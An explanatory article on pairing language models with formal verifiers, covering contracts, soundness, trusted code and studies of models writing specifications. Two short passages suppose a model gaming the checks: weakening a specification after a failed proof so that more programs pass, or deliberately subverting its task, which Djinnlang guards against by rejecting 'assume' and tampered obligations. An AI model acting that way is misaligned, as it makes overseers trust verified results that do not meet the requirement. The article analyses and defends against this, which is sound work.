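# Language models and formal verifiers: giving the reading of requirements to the model and the proof to the checker

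## Specifications, proof obligations and sound checkers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it should. It starts with a requirement, a description in ordinary language of what a person wants, which may be vague or incomplete. Someone turns the requirement into a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. A checker, any tool that mechanically decides whether a formal claim holds, then checks the program against the specification.

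Trained experts used to do nearly all of the writing, and it was slow. Many recent systems give it to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece, where each piece is a likely continuation of what came before. A likely continuation can be false, and nothing in the procedure tests for this. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* that a model can produce a formal specification with correct syntax that describes the wrong system, and the fault may surface only during verification. How much a checker can help depends on exactly what it checks, as a very small program can show.

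### A contract for the largest number

Take the requirement "return the largest number in a list". In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification for it looks like this:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall pos :: 0 <= pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] <= m
  ensures exists pos :: 0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == m
```

An array is a list of fixed length whose positions are numbered from zero. The sign `==>` means "implies" and `&&` means "and". The `requires` line means that the list is not empty, the `forall` line means that the result `m` is at least as large as every element, and the `exists` line means that `m` is one of the elements. An empty list has no largest number, so the specification has to exclude empty lists even though the requirement did not mention them.

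These lines form the method's contract. The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold before the method is called, so the caller of `Largest` must show that the list is not empty. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold whenever the method returns. Whoever writes the body must prove the postconditions and may assume the precondition in doing so.

The contract needs both postconditions. With only the `forall` line, a method that returns the sum of the elements' absolute values would satisfy it, and with only the `exists` line, so would a method that returns the first element. Koenig and Leino make the same point in *Getting Started with Dafny* with a method for absolute values. If the contract promises only that the result is zero or more, a body that always returns zero satisfies it. A weak contract also affects callers, because Dafny checks each method separately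 and lets a caller rely only on the contract. Dafny therefore cannot confirm from this contract that the absolute value of 3 is 3, even if the body computes it correctly.

Here is a body for `Largest`:

```
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
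    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `m`. The `invariant` lines are for the verifier and have no effect when the program runs, since the compiler omits specifications from the executable code, according to the Dafny reference manual. A loop may repeat any number of times, so a verifier cannot check the possible runs one by one. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Together, the invariants in `Largest` mean that `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements.

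A proof obligation is a logical formula that must be true for the program to meet its specification. This little method gives rise to a dozen or so, most of them trivial. On arrival at the loop, for instance, `m` must be the largest of the first one elements, and it is, since it equals `a[0]`. The obligation with some content concerns a pass on which the loop meets a larger number and replaces `m` by `a[i]`:

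```
(for all k with 0 ≤ k < i:  a[k] ≤ m)   and   m < a[i]
implies
for all k with 0 ≤ k < i + 1:  a[k] ≤ a[i]
```

This is true because the earlier elements are at most `m`, which is less than `a[i]`, and the only new element is `a[i]` itself. The loop stops when `i` is no longer less than the length of the list, and an invariant keeps `i` from exceeding that length, so the two are equal. The first `i` elements are then the whole list, and the invariants become the postconditions.

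Dafny adds some obligations that the programmer did not write. Every array access must stay within bounds, which for `a[0]` follows from the precondition. The loop must also terminate, and it does because the distance from `i` to the end of the array shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

Testing can miss an error that a proof attempt catches. Suppose the author starts both `m` and `i` at 0, which is a natural way to write such a loop. The method gives the right answer for every list that contains a number of zero or more, so tests on ages or prices will pass. For the list −3, −7, however, it returns 0 instead of −3. A proof attempt fails immediately, because `m` must equal one of the elements seen so far when the loop is reached, and no elements have been seen yet. Each test checks only one of infinitely many lists, while the formula above covers them all because its variables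 stand for any values.

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may do what. Freer and Subramanian (2026) report in *Lean*, their lecture notes on the proof assistant of that name, that a formal model of Cedar exposed four bugs that testing had missed. Cedar's developers still run 100 million tests a night to compare the model with the production code, which is a separate program in another language.

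### Three kinds of checker

Dafny is a program verifier, and so is Verus, which checks programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems code. A program verifier takes a program with its contracts and invariants in the text, works out the proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver, usually Z3. If the tool reports success, the solver has proved every obligation, and the program meets its contracts on every possible run. Errors are harder to interpret. Koenig and Leino explain that either the code and the annotations disagree or the tool cannot prove something that is true, and they admit that the two causes can be difficult to tell apart. The guide to Verus gives an example of disagreement, a function that multiplies a number by eight using a type that holds only −128 to 127. Verus rejects it, since 100 doubled is already too big, and accepts it once a precondition limits the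 input to numbers from −16 to 15. The guide also explains that solvers usually cannot complete a proof by induction, in which each case follows from the one before, unless the programmer lays out the steps.

A model checker explores the states of a system. TLC is the model checker for TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time, such as processors that share a memory. A TLA+ specification gives the possible starting states and a relation that determines which states can follow which. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) explains that TLC also needs a configuration that makes the system finite, such as three processors with at most three messages waiting for each, and one or more invariants, which are statements that should be true in every state the system can reach. TLC generates the starting states and then the states that can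 follow them, checking each against the invariants, until it finds no new states. When a state violates an invariant, TLC prints the sequence of steps that led there. Later versions also check liveness, the property that something desirable eventually happens.

If TLC finishes without an error, the claim holds for that finite instance but may fail for a larger one. TLC could run the `Largest` loop almost instantly on all 155 lists of one to three numbers drawn from 0 to 4. The faulty version that starts from zero would pass, because the instance contains no negative numbers.

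*Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, by Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, describes an error in a hardware protocol that keeps the memories of several processors consistent. The simplest scenario that produced the error needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. The team believes that only a proof could have exposed it, because an instance of that size has too many states to search. They worked for about seven months on two hand proofs and abandoned one of them halfway. On a later protocol, when the model checker TLC was available, they found about 70 errors in the TLA+ specification, roughly 90% of them with TLC. Most of the errors were introduced in translating an informal description into TLA+, a step that a language model now often performs.

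TLA+ users also use proof for claims about all sizes at once, following the same pattern as for the loop. To show that a statement holds in every reachable state, they look for an invariant that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies the statement.

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. They take a statement written in their logic, which can be about prime numbers as easily as `Largest`, and check a proof of it. In Lean, every proof becomes a term, a formal object that spells out all the reasoning, and a small program called the kernel checks that the term proves the statement. The reference kernel has about 8,000 lines. People seldom write terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and build the term. As Freer and Subramanian stress, the search can be as unreliable as it likes provided the kernel checks the result. If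 the kernel accepts the term, the statement follows from the axioms of the logic, so a theorem about `Largest` can cover lists of every length. A statement whose proof is rejected may still have a valid proof. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, so a careful user runs a command that lists everything the theorem depends on, including any such gap.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted part

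A checker is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if it accepts every true one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Results in logic from the 1930s imply that no checker can have both for all programs. Verifier builders generally aim for soundness and tolerate some rejections of correct programs, so a user can rely on a sound checker's acceptance but has to investigate a rejection.

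TLC fits this scheme if the claim is about the finite instance. With enough time and memory, it is sound and complete for such claims, except for a very small chance that it skips a state. This can happen because TLC recognises visited states by a short numerical fingerprint, which two states could share. It is unsound as a checker of claims about systems of every size. In a proof assistant, incompleteness shows up mostly in the search for a proof. Freer and Subramanian say that the existence of a proof and the ability to find one are separate questions.

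The phrase "given its stated assumptions" covers the trusted part of a verified system, which is everything whose error could make an accepted result wrong. For `Largest`, that includes the translation into formulas, the solver, the compiler and the machine. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) reports that Dafny's standard verifier and compiler have not been proved correct and that researchers have found soundness bugs in both. It presents proved replacements for part of the language. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) uses Rocq to prove that a large part of Verus's design is sound, but the proof does not cover the software that implements it. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the prover's check as assumptions,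 though it describes both as unlikely to fail.

Programmers can also add to what is trusted without proof. In Verus, `assume` makes the solver accept a formula as true, so after `assume(false)` it will accept that 2 + 2 = 5. More commonly, a programmer exempts the body of an input or output function from checking, and Verus assumes that the function meets its contract.

The invariants of `Largest` are outside the trusted part. If one is wrong, some obligation fails and Dafny rejects the program. A bad invariant can waste time, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a wrong program. The same is true of a mistake in the loop or in a Lean proof, but not of a mistake in the contract. Without the `exists` line, Dafny can correctly accept the method that adds up absolute values, because that method meets the remaining contract. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support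 Formal Verification*, from the documentation of the embedded-systems toolkit HAMR, explains that a wrong contract verifies just as cleanly as a right one. Engineers therefore still need concrete test cases after a complete proof, to find out whether the contract means what they think it means.

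## The argument for splitting the work

A short argument supports using a language model to read the requirement and a checker to give the verdict. Let R be the requirement, S the specification and P the program.

1. P meets S.
2. S captures R, meaning that S admits no behaviour that R rules out.
3. Therefore P meets R.

If the program P does only what the specification S allows, and S allows only what the requirements R allow, then P does only what R allows. Premise 1 relates two formal texts, so a sound checker can prove it, no matter who wrote P. A checker can't prove Premise 2, because it relates a formal text to what somebody wants, and no checker takes that as an input.

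Premise 2 requires S to allow only right behaviour, whereas a faithful specification also allows all right behaviour. Suppose a person wants the position of the largest number in a list, and S requires the first such position although any would do. S is too strict, so the checker will reject some good programs, but the person can still use any program that passes. A strict precondition has the opposite effect. Adding `requires a.Length > 10` to `Largest` makes the specification too weak, because the program can then do anything with lists of ten or fewer numbers.

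In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a person means and what a program does. One example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Each reading has its own formal specification. A checker can prove that a program satisfies one and violates the other, but it cannot determine which one the person meant. Lahiri concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. In a 2024 abstract, Lahiri had already written that a machine can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm ensures that the specification matches the intent.

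De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this point in 1979. Their *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a well-known attack on program verification, observed that requirements are informal and programs formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. Splitting the work keeps this informal step but moves it from the program to the specification, which helps if the specification is easier to judge, as it clearly is for `Largest`. De Millo and colleagues doubted that this holds for real software, whose specifications are often about as large as the systems themselves. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates.

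### Proofs from untrusted authors

Premise 1 holds even if the proof's author is unreliable, because a proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand may take 24 trial divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right, even if the answer was a guess or came from someone who often lies. In a formal proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check each step against the rules without understanding the idea behind the proof.

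This also answers the main complaint of De Millo and colleagues. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read, discuss and reuse its proof. Nobody would read a 20,000-line verification, they argued, so a programmer could accept it only on blind faith. Proof assistants use a program small enough for people to inspect to check the proof. This approach was already under development when their paper appeared.

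Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes two ways to limit the code that must be trusted to check a proof. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant such as Rocq stores the complete low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it later. Someone who writes their own checking program needs to trust only that program and the logic. The other design comes from Edinburgh LCF, which Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, places in the decade from 1975. Its designer, Robin Milner, had found that stored proofs filled the memory of an earlier system, whose computer could address little more than one megabyte. Edinburgh LCF therefore carried out each proof step without recording it and kept only the resulting theorem. Its programming language ensured that only axioms and inference rules could create a theorem. In either design,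 a mistake in the trusted code still breaks the guarantee. No design can remove the need for trust, so the aim, according to Naskrecki in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, is to concentrate it in a small amount of code.

In the 1990s, researchers applied the same idea to programs from strangers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee let an operating-system kernel publish a safety policy and accept machine code from anyone who attached a proof that the code obeyed it. They called this proof-carrying code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives the procedure in detail. The producer uses the code to compute a formula that, if true, implies the code is safe, and then proves the formula. The host recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. Tampering with the code changes the formula, so the old proof will usually fail.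 If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. A patent on the method, *Safe to execute verification of software*, lists as an advantage that the host does not need to know who produced the code or how.

The same reasoning holds if a language model replaces the unknown producer. But in proof-carrying code, the host writes the safety policy, whereas many current systems let the model write both the code and the specification it is checked against.

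### LLM-Modulo and intent formalization

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued for this split in automated planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced unaided could run without error and reach the goal. Asking the model to check its own work did not help. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. Its results got worse when it reviewed its own colourings, because it sometimes passed over a correct one and ended with a wrong one.

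Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, is a loop. The model proposes a plan, a set of critics checks it, and their feedback goes back to the model, which proposes another. Some critics check style and may themselves be language models. The critics that check correctness must be sound, and the system returns a plan only if all of these accept it. The system's soundness therefore comes from these critics, while its completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a plan that works. With an automatic plan validator as critic, the success rate on a standard block-stacking problem rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On a version with disguised names, it reached only about 10% because the model rarely produced a plausible plan.

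The scores are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries and are no guide to current models. The design does not depend on them. A better language model reaches an acceptable plan sooner, but an accepted plan is still one that works according to a formal model of the domain, which lists the possible actions and their effects. Kambhampati and colleagues have experts build that formal model once for each domain, with a language model's help, and have users complete the description of each problem. They keep people out of the inner loop, partly because a person who keeps prompting can unknowingly steer the language model to the answer. The human work therefore falls under premise 2.

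Lahiri made premise 2 the subject of a research programme on intent formalization, the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. These specifications fall on a spectrum with four levels. A test gives one input and the expected output. A code contract is a condition that the program evaluates as it runs. A logical contract, such as the one for `Largest`, can refer to all elements of a list or all possible inputs, and needs a program verifier. At the far end, a specification in a domain-specific language is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it, as 3DGen does for binary message formats.

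The levels differ in how well they support each premise. A person can easily say whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, so a test supports premise 2 well, but it doesn't specify the result for any other list. A proof of a logical contract holds for every list, but fewer people can read the contract and notice a mistake. Domain-specific languages ease this conflict by covering only one kind of problem. Lahiri expects teams to choose a level according to how much reliability they need, and sees value even in a few tests aimed at the most ambiguous points of a request, which is the TiCoder system's approach. A partial specification like this supports only the conclusion that the program meets the part of the requirement that somebody formalized.

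### Who writes what

In its smallest role, a model writes only the proof for an existing program and specification, as in the AutoVerus system for Rust. At the other extreme, the model writes the specification, the program and the proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes CLEVER, a benchmark that requires all three, plus a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification. That extra proof makes part of premise 2 formal, but only because somebody has already written the reference, which a user with a new requirement does not have.

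In another common arrangement, the model translates a question into formulas and a solver finds the answer. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using the solver Z3. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday, and they want to find a day when all three are free. The model's first set of formulas included these three statements but not that David is busy on Wednesday and Thursday, or the equivalent facts about Emma and Alex. Everyone being free on all four days satisfies those formulas, so Z3 could return Wednesday, when only Emma is free, without making an error. The second version adds the missing facts, which leaves only Tuesday.

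Two recent systems divide the work differently. One takes the specification away from the model, and the other does without a sound checker.

**A person specifies and the model implements.** Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which people write only specifications. A translator turns them into Dafny proof obligations, and a model writes the program and all the proofs. Their specification of the largest number has the same two conditions as the contract for `Largest`: the result is in the list, and no element exceeds it. The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. If pre(x) is the precondition and q(x, o) means that o is an acceptable output for the input x, there are two further obligations:

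```
for all x, o1, o2:  pre(x) and q(x, o1) and q(x, o2)  implies  o1 = o2
for all x:          pre(x)  implies  there is an o with q(x, o)
```

The first means that there is at most one acceptable output, and the second that there is at least one. For the largest number, the first is easy to prove. Any two acceptable results are both in the list, and each is at least as large as everything in the list, so each is at least as large as the other and they must be equal. The proof fails if either condition is missing. For the list 3, 7, both 7 and 8 are acceptable without the membership condition, and both 3 and 7 are acceptable without the size condition. Djinnlang would therefore reject both incomplete contracts for `Largest`. But it would accept a specification of the smallest number, which is just as unambiguous. The test removes the model's freedom to choose an output but cannot show that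 the person asked for the right one.

Henniger and colleagues give two reasons for being this strict. A model may misread a specification or deliberately subvert its task, so it should have no choice about what the program computes. And if the specification fixes every output, nobody needs to read the generated code. To enforce these limits on the model, their tool regenerates the obligations before each check, compares them word for word with those in the model's file, and searches that file for constructs such as `assume`. The method also reveals contradictions in a specification early, because the second obligation then has no proof. The team found four bugs in its draft specification of Djinnlang's own translator through obligations that nobody could prove.

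Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved all 256 obligations for three programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small language. Including one round of optimization, this cost about $1,026 at list prices with Claude Fable 5.1 and $47 with GPT-6 Astra. The specification does not cover speed, and on the hardest Sudoku puzzles Claude Fable 5.1's optimized solver took 0.13 seconds while GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8. The method also cannot cover concurrent programs or code that must not leak secrets through its timing.

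The greater burden falls on the person, who has to decide everything, down to the wording of error messages. The translator's specification has 4,088 lines and its implementation 4,715. This supports De Millo and colleagues' doubt about the size of specifications, although the team deliberately repeated statements so that the verifier could compare them. For the three test programs, a language model wrote the specifications and the researchers checked them carefully. Premise 2 then depends on how well people read specifications, much as it does when writing them is officially the model's job.

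**The model does both in ordinary language.** *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) presents NLForge, which looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as reading past the end of an array. It starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards. For each function, a model writes a short summary of what the function does and what callers must ensure, for example that a certain pointer has not been freed. The model then judges each function, assuming that the summaries of the functions it calls are right. Dafny also verifies programs method by method, but NLForge uses prose instead of formulas and relies on the model's judgement rather than a proof.

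Li and Song hope to avoid the work of writing formal annotations, which has long kept people from using verifiers. They also expect models to handle prose more consistently than rigid notation, because models learned from so much prose, and they point out that prose can express more than the notation can.

Li and Song tested NLForge on 2,786 tasks from a software verification competition. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised 354 false alarms, and 4 of its 1,170 "safe" verdicts were wrong. With GPT-5.4, it raised 230 false alarms, and 165 of its 1,455 "safe" verdicts were wrong. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no errors but left 247 tasks undecided, whereas the models answered every time. Wrong "safe" verdicts matter most to someone who wants assurance, and Sonnet's rate is low enough to be useful, particularly for programs on which a sound tool reaches no verdict. But Li and Song could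 identify the 4 wrong verdicts only because the benchmark includes the answers. They conclude that the models cannot yet serve as sound verifiers on their own, and recommend them for finding bugs and setting priorities.

*HoarePrompt Structural Reasoning About Program Correctness in Natural Language* reports on a tool that uses no specification. A model describes the program's states in prose and then judges the program directly against the requirement. This improved a standard measure of classification quality by 61% over asking a model to reason step by step. The approach has an advantage over splitting the work because it involves no translation and so can't introduce translation errors. However, both premises then depend on a single fallible judgement.

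| Variant | Requirement | Specification | Program | Proof | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional verification | person | person | person | person, with a solver or tactics | The program meets the person's specification |
| Proof-carrying code | host | host | untrusted producer | untrusted producer | The code obeys the host's safety policy |
| Proofs for existing code | person | person | person | model | The program meets the given specification |
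| Model translates, solver answers | person | model | none | solver | The answer satisfies the model's formulas |
| LLM-Modulo | person | experts and users, with a model's help | model writes a plan | critics check the plan directly | The plan works in the formal model of the domain |
| Model writes everything formal | person | model | model | model | The program meets the model's specification |
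| Djinnlang | person | person | model | model | Every output is the only one the specification allows |
| NLForge | person | none; model writes prose summaries | person | none; model gives a judgement | Nothing; only measured error rates are available |

### How acceptance favours weak specifications

When the model writes the specification, the checker tends to let specifications that are too weak through more easily, rather than filter them out. A weak specification demands less of the program, so it usually leaves less to prove.

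An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model writes 100 specifications, 90 faithful and 10 too weak. It then finds a program and proof that the checker accepts for 40% of the faithful ones and 95% of the weak ones. That gives 36 accepted results with a faithful specification and, on average, 9.5 with a weak one. About 21% of the accepted results (9.5 of 45.5) rest on a weak specification, though only 10% of the attempts did. The checker has made no error, and premise 1 is true of every accepted result.

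In general, if w is the share of weak specifications, and proofs succeed with probability a for faithful ones and b for weak ones, the weak share among accepted results is

```
w·b / (w·b + (1 − w)·a)
```

This is larger than w whenever b is larger than a. A better prover helps by narrowing the gap between a and b. If the success rate on faithful specifications doubles to 80%, the weak share falls to about 12%. Better translation helps more in this example. If only one specification in 100 is weak and the success rates stay at their original values, the weak share is about 2%.

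Retrying until the checker accepts something does not repair premise 2, and it can do harm, depending largely on what the model may change between attempts. If the model keeps each specification and looks only for new programs and proofs, more results based on faithful specifications are gradually accepted, and the share of accepted results that rest on weak specifications falls towards the original 10% but never below it. If the model replaces the specification after each failure with a new one of the same average quality, all 100 requirements eventually get an accepted result, but about 21 of these rest on a weak specification.

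The outcome is worse if the model responds to a failed proof by weakening the specification. In the example, proofs fail for 54 faithful specifications. If the model weakens 18 of them and its proofs then succeed 95% of the time, it adds about 17 accepted programs, and the share of accepted programs with weak specifications rises to about 42%. The number of accepted programs also rises by more than a third, so a team that counts only acceptances would see an improvement.

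De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that a proof that a program agrees with its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. They said this independence is lost when somebody changes the specification because of what a failure revealed about the program. They also thought that nobody could design real software without such changes. A system can at least keep the model from making them unnoticed. In the Djinnlang experiments, neither model was allowed to change a specification, and when a proof failed because the translator's draft was wrong, the draft had to be corrected before the model could continue.

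## From requirement to specification: what the model contributes

The 10% share of weak specifications in the last example was invented. The real share depends on how well a model turns requirements into specifications. The model has to find the claims in the text, match the words to the program's variables, choose a reading where the text is ambiguous, fill in what the author left out, and write the formula. It often does all this in one pass, so a person sees only the finished formula.

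### From sentence to formula

A short text can contain many claims. In one problem from the programming-contest site Codeforces, the input is a list of stick lengths, and the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. The list is guaranteed to allow at least one rectangle. For the lengths 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the possible rectangles are 1 by 2, 2 by 8 and 1 by 8, with values of 18, 25 and 40.5, so the answer is 1, 1, 2, 2.

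In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications for this problem and hundreds of others. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required a rectangle but left out the minimum, so it also accepted 1, 1, 8, 8. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal numbers, which did not have to come from the list.

The words of a requirement also need counterparts in the program. One flight-control component receives three values of the same signal and must pass on the middle one as long as nothing has failed. In its C code, the three values are `ia`, `ib` and `ic`, the output is `sel_val`, and "nothing has failed" becomes `rtDW.Delay1_DSTATE[2] == 0`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made these connections in SpecVerify, a system that Wang, Farrell and colleagues built and tested in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025). With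 the older NASA tools used for comparison, people make the connections by hand, and they also make mistakes. In one NASA specification, someone had connected a condition to the constant 0 instead of to an operation that adds one, so the tool ignored cases in which an input exceeded 50.

Writing the formula is a separate skill. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote Rocq specifications for 164 small programming problems. Rocq could process 78% of the specifications from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only 8% of those from DeepSeek-V3.1. Of the three best models' failures, 45% involved mixing up types, such as two kinds of whole number that Rocq treats as different types, and 22% involved using a library without importing it.

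Rocq reports such errors immediately, but it accepts a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. In one problem, the answer is the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a condition that no occurrence of the answer may come after any occurrence of a longest string. For the list ["a", "a"], where "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, the condition requires 1 ≤ 0, so no answer satisfies it.

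### Two ways to remove duplicates

The stick problem has a definite meaning that a careful reader can find. Lahiri's request to remove duplicates does not, since 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can become either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. For a person who wants 1, 3, 4, Lahiri gives a postcondition with two parts: the result may contain only numbers that occur once in the input, and it must contain all of them. An equivalent check in Python is:

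```
once = [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
assert set(result) == set(once)
```

The postcondition distinguishes the two readings. The list 1, 3, 4 satisfies it, while 1, 2, 3, 4 violates it because the input contains 2 twice.

It is still too weak, because 4, 3, 1, 1 also passes. Comparing the lists as sets ignores the order of the numbers and how often each appears. A stricter version of the last line would be:

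```
assert result == once
```

This version allows only 1, 3, 4, in that order, but the request did not mention order. If the person does not care about order, the stricter version will reject good programs. Even after choosing the right reading, the model has to decide whether order matters, which the text leaves open.

### Ambiguity, missing cases, background knowledge and contradiction

"Remove duplicates" is ambiguous in a way that closer reading cannot resolve, since both readings fit the words. Other requirements are clear but omit cases, as "return the largest number in a list" omits the empty list. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a larger example, a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove anything about the queue, someone has to decide whether a request for memory can fail, which operations happen as one indivisible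 step, and whether the proof should cover the order of the items or only memory safety. If a model writes the specification without asking, it makes these decisions itself.

Authors also leave things out because every expert knows them. For an airspeed monitor, the NASA team added the assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not add it, and Wang and colleagues doubted whether anyone should, since the requirements document does not state it.

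Sometimes the missing knowledge concerns the formal language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied translations of textbook theorems into Lean. One theorem is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. A mathematician takes for granted that the inverses exist, but Lean's mathematical library gives every square matrix an "inverse", which by convention is the zero matrix if no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but does not contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

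The model should translate contradictory requirements without resolving the conflict. Suppose one requirement is that a door unlocks whenever the fire alarm sounds, and another is that it stays locked at night. A faithful translation of both gives a specification that no program can meet, and the failed proof can alert people to the conflict. If the translation instead gives the alarm priority, the proof may succeed and nobody learns of the conflict.

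In the SpecVerify experiment, the document defined "miscompare" as a difference between the input signals, but the requirements and the code used a majority vote, in which one signal differs from the other two. SpecVerify could not recognise the mismatch.

Wang and colleagues concluded that language models cannot improve or extend a requirement. That fits what Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but newer models differ. Some theorems in Zhang and colleagues' textbooks are false as printed. GPT-6 Astra translated four of these literally, while Claude Opus 5.5 repaired them, for instance by requiring a space to be nonempty. Such a repair is useful if the person is told about it and risky if they aren't.

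### The usual meaning and this person's meaning

Lahiri argues that a human developer settles an ambiguity through conversation and knowledge of the field, whereas a language model matches patterns in its training data. Lahiri did not measure this, but one would expect it from a program that produces likely continuations. The usual code for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, as does the response Lahiri describes as typical of a language model. Two people who type the same words but mean different things will get the same answer, apart from random variation, so at least one of them will get the wrong program.

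The usual meaning is often good enough. Suppose 95 of 100 people who write "remove duplicates" want to keep one copy of each item. A model given only those words does best by always choosing that reading. For a short script whose author will look at the output, a 5% risk of misreading may be acceptable.

Larger requirements contain many such choices. If there are ten independent choices, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The errors also fall repeatedly on people who intend the less likely reading, such as an auditor who wants only the invoice numbers that occur exactly once. Asking the model again will usually produce the same answer, but additional evidence, such as surrounding code, an example or a reply to a question, can change which reading is most likely.

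### SpecVerify and NASA's tools

SpecVerify includes a comparison with specifications that experts had already written. The requirements come from a set of flight-control problems that Lockheed Martin developed, and a NASA team had formalized them with two tools, FRET and CoCoSim. In FRET, an engineer rewrites each requirement in a restricted form of English, which the tool translates into temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time. CoCoSim then turns the result into conditions that it checks on a model of the system.

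Wang and colleagues used nine of the systems, which had 58 requirements in total and 41 to 251 lines of C code each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each requirement together with the code, wrote a semi-formal summary that a person could review, and turned it into C assertions. ESBMC, a model checker that explores runs of C programs up to a limited number of steps, then checked the assertions.

The model wrote specifications logically equivalent to NASA's for 46 of the 58 requirements (79%). The researchers judged equivalence by hand. The NASA team had formalized only 54 requirements, partly because temporal logic could not express the rest, so the model matched 85% of the specifications available for comparison. Its errors included two misunderstandings, two missing assumptions and a pair of assertions that were each attached to the other's requirement.

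SpecVerify and CoCoSim each completed verification for 27 of the 58 requirements. Thirteen of those 27 belong to a single system that the study marks as a training case, and without that system each tool completed 14 of 45. Most of SpecVerify's incomplete cases ran out of time. SpecVerify had no false positives and two false negatives, compared with two and six for CoCoSim. That difference comes more from the checkers than from the translation, because CoCoSim's count includes cases in which its solver mishandled sines and cosines.

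The choice of language model mattered a great deal. A ChatGPT model made 23 errors in its assertions and completed only 15 requirements. Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller, failed at every task. These models all date from 2024, so the results show that the translation was already feasible then, but they are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

### Specifications for contest problems

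A specification can go wrong in its precondition or its postcondition, and each can accept too much or too little. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that must find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or return −1 if k is absent.

| Mistake in the specification | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition rejects a valid input | It requires each number to be larger than the one before, which excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Too weak: the program may do anything with lists that contain repeats |
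| Precondition accepts an invalid input | It does not require a sorted list, so it admits 3, 2, 3 | Too strict: a correct program that relies on sorting fails |
| Postcondition rejects a correct output | It does not allow −1 | Too strict: no program can succeed when k is absent |
| Postcondition accepts a wrong output | It allows any position of k, such as 3 for k = 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Too weak: a program that returns a later position passes |

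An omitted assumption about the input therefore tends to block good programs, whereas an omitted condition on the output lets bad ones through.

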